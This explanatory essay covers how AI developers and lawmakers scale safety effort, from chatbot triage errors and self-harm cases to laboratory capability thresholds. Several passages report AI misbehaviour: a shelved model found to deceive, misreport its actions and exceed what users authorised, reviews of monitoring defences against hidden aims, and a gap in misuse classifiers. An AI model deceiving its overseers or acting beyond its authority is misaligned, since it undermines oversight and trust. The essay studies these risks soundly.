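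The case for fixed categories is strong where the boundary depends on something an inspector can observe, such as the fuel a heater burns, but weaker where it depends on the company's account of what its software is for. In the second case, publishing the reasons for an exemption would let competitors, hospitals and injured patients challenge it. This would add very little work for the company, which already has to write the assessment.

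## How can effort be scaled when a general-purpose model has no fixed context?

The manufacturer of a gas heater's controller knows what it will be used for, but the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't. The same model can write a birthday poem for one person, advise another about chest pain and, through another company's software, direct a robot arm's movements. No single rating for severity, exposure or controllability fits all three uses.

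| Use | Worst credible harm | Who could get hurt | Who could prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birthday poem | None | Nobody | Not applicable |
| Advice on chest pain | Death | A user who is having a heart attack | The user, who may not know that the answer is wrong |
| Commands to a robot arm | Death | Any worker within reach | A worker near the emergency stop, if there is time |

Averaging a general-purpose model's risk over all its uses would hide the dangerous ones. Suppose a model gives a million answers a day, of which 1,000 are about chest pain, and 50 of those tell someone having a heart attack to wait until Monday to see a doctor. Those 50 are 5% of the chest pain answers but only 0.005% of the total. Grading the whole model by its worst use would waste effort, because writing a poem would then need as much safety work as controlling a robot arm.

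Developers can instead grade the model's most dangerous abilities, have each deployment graded separately, or judge the risk while a conversation is going on.

### Grading the model or the deployment

For the worst harms, the largest AI laboratories scale their effort to what the model can do. They choose a severe harm, such as an attack with a biological weapon, and identify the abilities a model would need to help someone cause it. They test for those abilities before release and add safeguards if the model has them or may be close. They don't need to estimate exposure, because a laboratory with hundreds of millions of users can assume that somebody will try to use the model to cause the harm.

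The method finds models with dangerous capabilities, but not models that are dangerous because they make mistakes. For example, testing a chatbot's knowledge of weapons will not reveal that it mistakes a heart attack for indigestion.

Grading each deployment works better for such mistakes. A hospital that builds a triage program on a general-purpose model knows its patients, its staff and what happens after each answer, so it can analyse the hazards much as it would for other medical software. But it can't inspect the training data, and the developer may replace the model every few months. NIST's workshop notice, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the matters the agency still has to clarify.

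The developer of a consumer chatbot is also its deployer, with no hospital or similar institution between the company and the user. It can learn the context of a question only from what the user writes.

### Grading the conversation

A chatbot company can run a classifier on users' messages to look for signs that someone is in danger. If the classifier finds any, the company can change the answer, show a crisis line or ask a person to review the conversation. This lets the company put more effort into the few conversations where someone could die.

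In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users that month, so this is about 1.2 million people a week.

Suppose a classifier checks a million users, of whom 1,500 are at risk. It flags 90% of those at risk and 1% of everyone else:

| | At risk | Not at risk |
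|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 |

Only 12% of the flagged users are at risk, so if the company called the police about all of them, nearly nine in ten calls would be mistaken. A stricter classifier might flag 60% of those at risk and 0.1% of the others. About half of its flags would be right, but it would miss 600 at-risk people instead of 150.

The sensible solution is to match the response to the strength of the evidence. Showing a crisis line to someone who doesn't need it does little harm, so weak evidence is enough. Contacting a parent or the emergency services requires much stronger evidence and usually a human reviewer. In September 2025, OpenAI began a version of this by alerting parents whose accounts were linked to their teenager's if reviewers saw signs of acute distress.

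### A test of urgent-care advice

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. Because the company had chosen the context itself, outsiders could test the product for that use. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) asked the chatbot how urgently patients needed care. Doctors wrote 60 cases from 21 fields of medicine, and the researchers presented each in 16 versions, for 960 answers in total. The versions differed in details such as the patient's race and gender, and whether someone had played down the symptoms.

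Three doctors independently placed each case in one of four levels, from non-urgent to emergency. The chatbot did well on the two middle levels, according to *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, an article from the AAFP, a US association of family doctors. It did much worse at the extremes, recommending care that was too urgent in 65% of non-urgent cases and not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies.

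The chatbot recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions, which have well-known symptoms. But it underestimated the urgency of approaching respiratory failure and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Some patients who needed an emergency department were advised to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

The chatbot's advice was much more likely to shift, mostly towards less urgent care, when symptoms were played down. epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) reports an odds ratio of 11.7 for this shift. If the advice would otherwise have shifted in 5% of cases, that ratio would raise the figure to 38%. The researchers found no significant effect of race or gender. epocrates also gives error rates of 35% for non-urgent cases and 48% for emergencies, but these appear to be the shares the chatbot got right, since they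 are what remains after subtracting the 65% and 52% from 100%.

Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026) also reports that suicide alerts sometimes appeared in lower-risk cases and failed to appear in higher-risk ones. A company that scales its response to the conversation needs alerts to match the level of risk.

This was an experiment, so it is good evidence that playing down symptoms changes the chatbot's advice. It doesn't show that anyone was injured, because the patients were invented. The 960 answers came from 60 cases, so they carry less information than answers about 960 separate patients would. A real user might also mention a worsening symptom in a second message, or ignore the advice and call an ambulance.

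How users act on the advice corresponds to controllability in a car, and a separate experiment suggests that it matters a great deal. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 British adults ten medical scenarios and randomly assigned them to use one of three chatbots or their usual source of information. When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 35% of the time, and they chose the right level of care no more often than people using their usual sources. The models were older, but the result is a reason not to treat a model's test score as the accuracy of the advice people end up with.

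Exposure is easier to judge. Digital Health cites an OpenAI estimate that around 40 million people a day seek health advice from the company's chatbot. If one in 1,000 of them had an emergency and the 52% error rate applied, the chatbot would advise about 21,000 people a day to seek care later than they should. Both assumptions are rough. Some of those people would have stayed at home anyway, and the chatbot might send others to hospital who wouldn't otherwise have gone. To estimate the injuries, researchers would have to follow real users and compare them with similar people who didn't ask a chatbot.

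The health-test scores that companies publish for their own models also need checking. On 22 September 2026, nearly three weeks after GPT-6 Astra went on sale, OpenAI (2026) corrected the results it had published for the model because it had set up the test wrongly.

### Self-harm: allegations, associations and causes

The evidence on self-harm is weaker, and much of it comes from lawsuits. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the companion chatbot Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed. Character Technologies and its co-defendant Google agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and several others, so no jury decided whether the chatbot caused the death.

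In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI over his suicide. They allege that its systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, yet nobody intervened and ChatGPT kept talking to him. If that is true, OpenAI detected the risk but failed to respond to it properly. OpenAI denied responsibility in a November 2025 court filing, saying that he had had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

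Both accounts could be accurate, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line 100 times and still make matters worse in another message. A court has to decide whether the product was a substantial cause of one death, not whether chatbots raise the suicide rate.

OpenAI's estimate of 1.2 million users a week shows at most an association between using a chatbot and being suicidal. People who are already suicidal may turn to a chatbot because it is available at any hour, just as they might search the web. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial with 981 people that had a similar limitation. Participants who used the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it. But the researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, not the amount of use, so loneliness may have caused the heavy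 use.

Researchers can't feasibly run a trial large enough to measure a chatbot's effect on suicide deaths. Suppose they gave a chatbot to a million people and kept it from another million, and 100 people in each group would normally die by suicide in a year. If the chatbot raised the rate by 5%, the groups would have 105 and 100 deaths, and chance alone would usually produce a bigger gap. No ethics board would approve the trial anyway. However, researchers can measure whether a chatbot gives dangerous answers to people in distress, and companies can reduce those answers without waiting for proof that they affect deaths.

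OpenAI reported such a measurement in October 2025. On a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, its updated model met the company's standard for good behaviour 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose the conversations because they were hard, so the 9% isn't the failure rate in everyday use. But the company also wrote the standard and graded its own model.

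### The laboratories' thresholds for mass injury

The leading laboratories have written formal safety frameworks for harm on a much larger scale. The table uses Anthropic's policy from its third version (February 2026) onward, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025).

| | Harm | What triggers extra work | The extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
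| Anthropic | Catastrophes from chemical or biological weapons, from models that act against their developer's intentions, or from AI that automates AI research | For example, a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make such a weapon | Filters against misuse, protection against theft of the model, and a regular published report on the remaining risk |
| OpenAI | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, cyberattacks or AI self-improvement | Safeguards before release at High, and during development as well at Critical |
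| Google DeepMind | Harm "at severe scale" from weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation or loss of control | Tests suggest that a model is close to a "critical capability level" | A plan to reduce the risk, and a review of the safety argument before release |

These levels look like safety integrity levels but specify less. SIL 2 sets a maximum failure rate, whereas "High" means that a model has a certain ability, and the laboratory then decides whether its safeguards are good enough. There is no agreed figure for how often a filter may let through a request for help with a weapon.

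The laboratories can also rewrite their own thresholds, whereas a carmaker can't redefine level D when its brakes turn out to need it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) records that, between its first and second risk reports, the company changed its thresholds for automated research and for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Such changes can be justified, because early thresholds for an unfamiliar technology are bound to be crude.

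Anthropic made a bigger change in February. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes a critic's complaint that the third version of the policy dropped commitments to slow down or stop, regardless of what competitors did, if the company couldn't show that the risk was low. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He also argues that a company has more influence on the industry if it has one of the best models. That may be right, but a stopping rule that depends on competitors protects the people at risk much less.

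### Casualty thresholds in law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

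The law's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on each new model before release. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. But each developer sets its own capability thresholds, so the law's 50-person threshold determines which risks the framework covers but not how safe the model must be.

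New York's legislature originally set the threshold in its RAISE Act at 100 deaths or serious injuries. Amendments in 2026 adopted California's threshold of "more than 50" and much of California's wording. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will then have 72 hours to report a safety incident. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

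The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations. Systemic risk can come from a model's reach as well as its abilities, and the EU has no casualty threshold for these models. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how developers can meet their duties under the Act. Developers who follow the code must assess four risks in every case: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They also define levels of risk, decide in advance which are acceptable, and hold back or restrict a model that exceeds the acceptable levels. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties for these developers since August 2026.

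Under the code, a developer must report a serious incident within ten days if its model was involved and even one person died. California's SB 53 also requires a report if a developer loses control of a model and even one person is hurt as a result. But if 60 people died by suicide in separate homes after bad advice from the same chatbot, their deaths would not count as a catastrophe under SB 53, because they were not a single incident and the chatbot did none of the things listed in the law.

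### Do the frameworks change decisions?

OpenAI's releases in September 2026 are a useful test because one model crossed the company's highest threshold and another failed more ordinary checks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Someone who used this ability against a hospital or a power grid could injure people.

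OpenAI released the model two days later. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company had significantly strengthened the protections against harmful use. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) adds that only businesses had access at first, so that they could repair weaknesses. The threshold therefore seems to have changed how OpenAI released the model without preventing the release.

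OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the company had found high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the original request without checking back. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it kept to what users had authorised and whether it reported its actions honestly.

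OpenAI's decision to shelve the model is evidence that safety tests can stop a product, but not that the casualty thresholds work, because OpenAI's stated reasons were deception and unauthorised actions, not a new ability to cause mass injury. OpenAI also gave up less than it might have, since GPT-6 Astra was already on sale and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. The decision doesn't show how dangerous the model was. A model that hides a failed software test could also hide a wrong drug dose, but how often it would hurt someone depends on where people use it.

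In October, three reviewers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against the company's intentions (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic had based the claim on several lines of defence: the models probably couldn't do much in secret, they probably had no serious hidden aims, and monitoring would probably catch them if they misbehaved.

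The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They had much less confidence in the other defences, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Limited ability offers less protection as models improve, so the report's conclusion could be correct for the summer's models but unreliable for the next ones.

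The review doesn't show that the risk was low, because METR worked only from Anthropic's own internal report. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Because the models were already in use, the review is a weak test of whether outside criticism would stop a release.

METR had more access for a second review in November, which covered AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the risk was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying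 the evidence could help other developers move faster.

Outside reviews seem to change what companies write. After criticising the same section of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) expected the company to revise the public version. Cases in which a review changed what a company released are harder to find.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Anthropic has promised evaluators access similar to an employee's, which should help them find problems but wouldn't let them stop a release. Even an auditor with full authority would need a way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for doing this.

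Safeguards can also fail after a company has decided to use them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security blogger, describes an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that Anthropic relied on against chemical and biological misuse. The threshold had triggered the right safeguard, but Anthropic hadn't noticed the gap in it earlier. When it did, it raised its rating of the past risk, though only to "low".

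### Do casualty thresholds neglect individual injuries?

Critics object that a framework built around thousands of deaths ignores people chatbots may be hurting now. In December 2025, dozens of US state attorneys general wrote to AI companies about harmful and delusional conversations. They asked for independent audits and asked the companies to treat mental-health incidents as seriously as security breaches.

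The developers mainly reply that they deal with such harms elsewhere. In October 2025 OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies to the tests it runs on every new model. In March 2026 it indefinitely halted a sexually explicit chatbot and wanted to study how intimate conversations affect users, according to Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026). OpenAI didn't need a casualty threshold to make that decision, though it was also cutting back on side projects at the time.

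They can also argue that the two kinds of harm need different methods, because a company can measure and correct bad answers to people in distress every week but can't learn about biological attacks by trial and error. That difference justifies handling the two separately, but it is a less persuasive reason for handling harm to people in distress less strictly, because a suicide is irreversible too.

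The number of users makes the gap more serious. If one in 100,000 of the 1.2 million people whom OpenAI counts each week died because of a bad answer, there would be 12 deaths a week, or more than 600 a year, each in a separate incident. If the chatbot talked one in 50,000 out of suicide, it would save twice as many. Neither rate is known, and both are far too small for a company to notice without looking for them.

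Lawmakers have begun to fill the gap with separate rules. California's SB 243, also in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. The requirement applies no matter how few people are at risk. From July 2027, operators must also report how many referrals they made each year, which will show how often the safeguard is used but not whether it helps.

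The critics are right that separate rules haven't removed one difference between how mass harm and self-harm are handled. OpenAI's framework for mass harm requires the company to finish certain work before releasing a model that reaches a given level of ability. When OpenAI published its self-harm results, it reported a score of 91% but didn't say what score would have blocked release. A developer could set that threshold in advance, as Waymo's Safety Board does with its targets, and count expected deaths across all users in a year instead of in a single incident.
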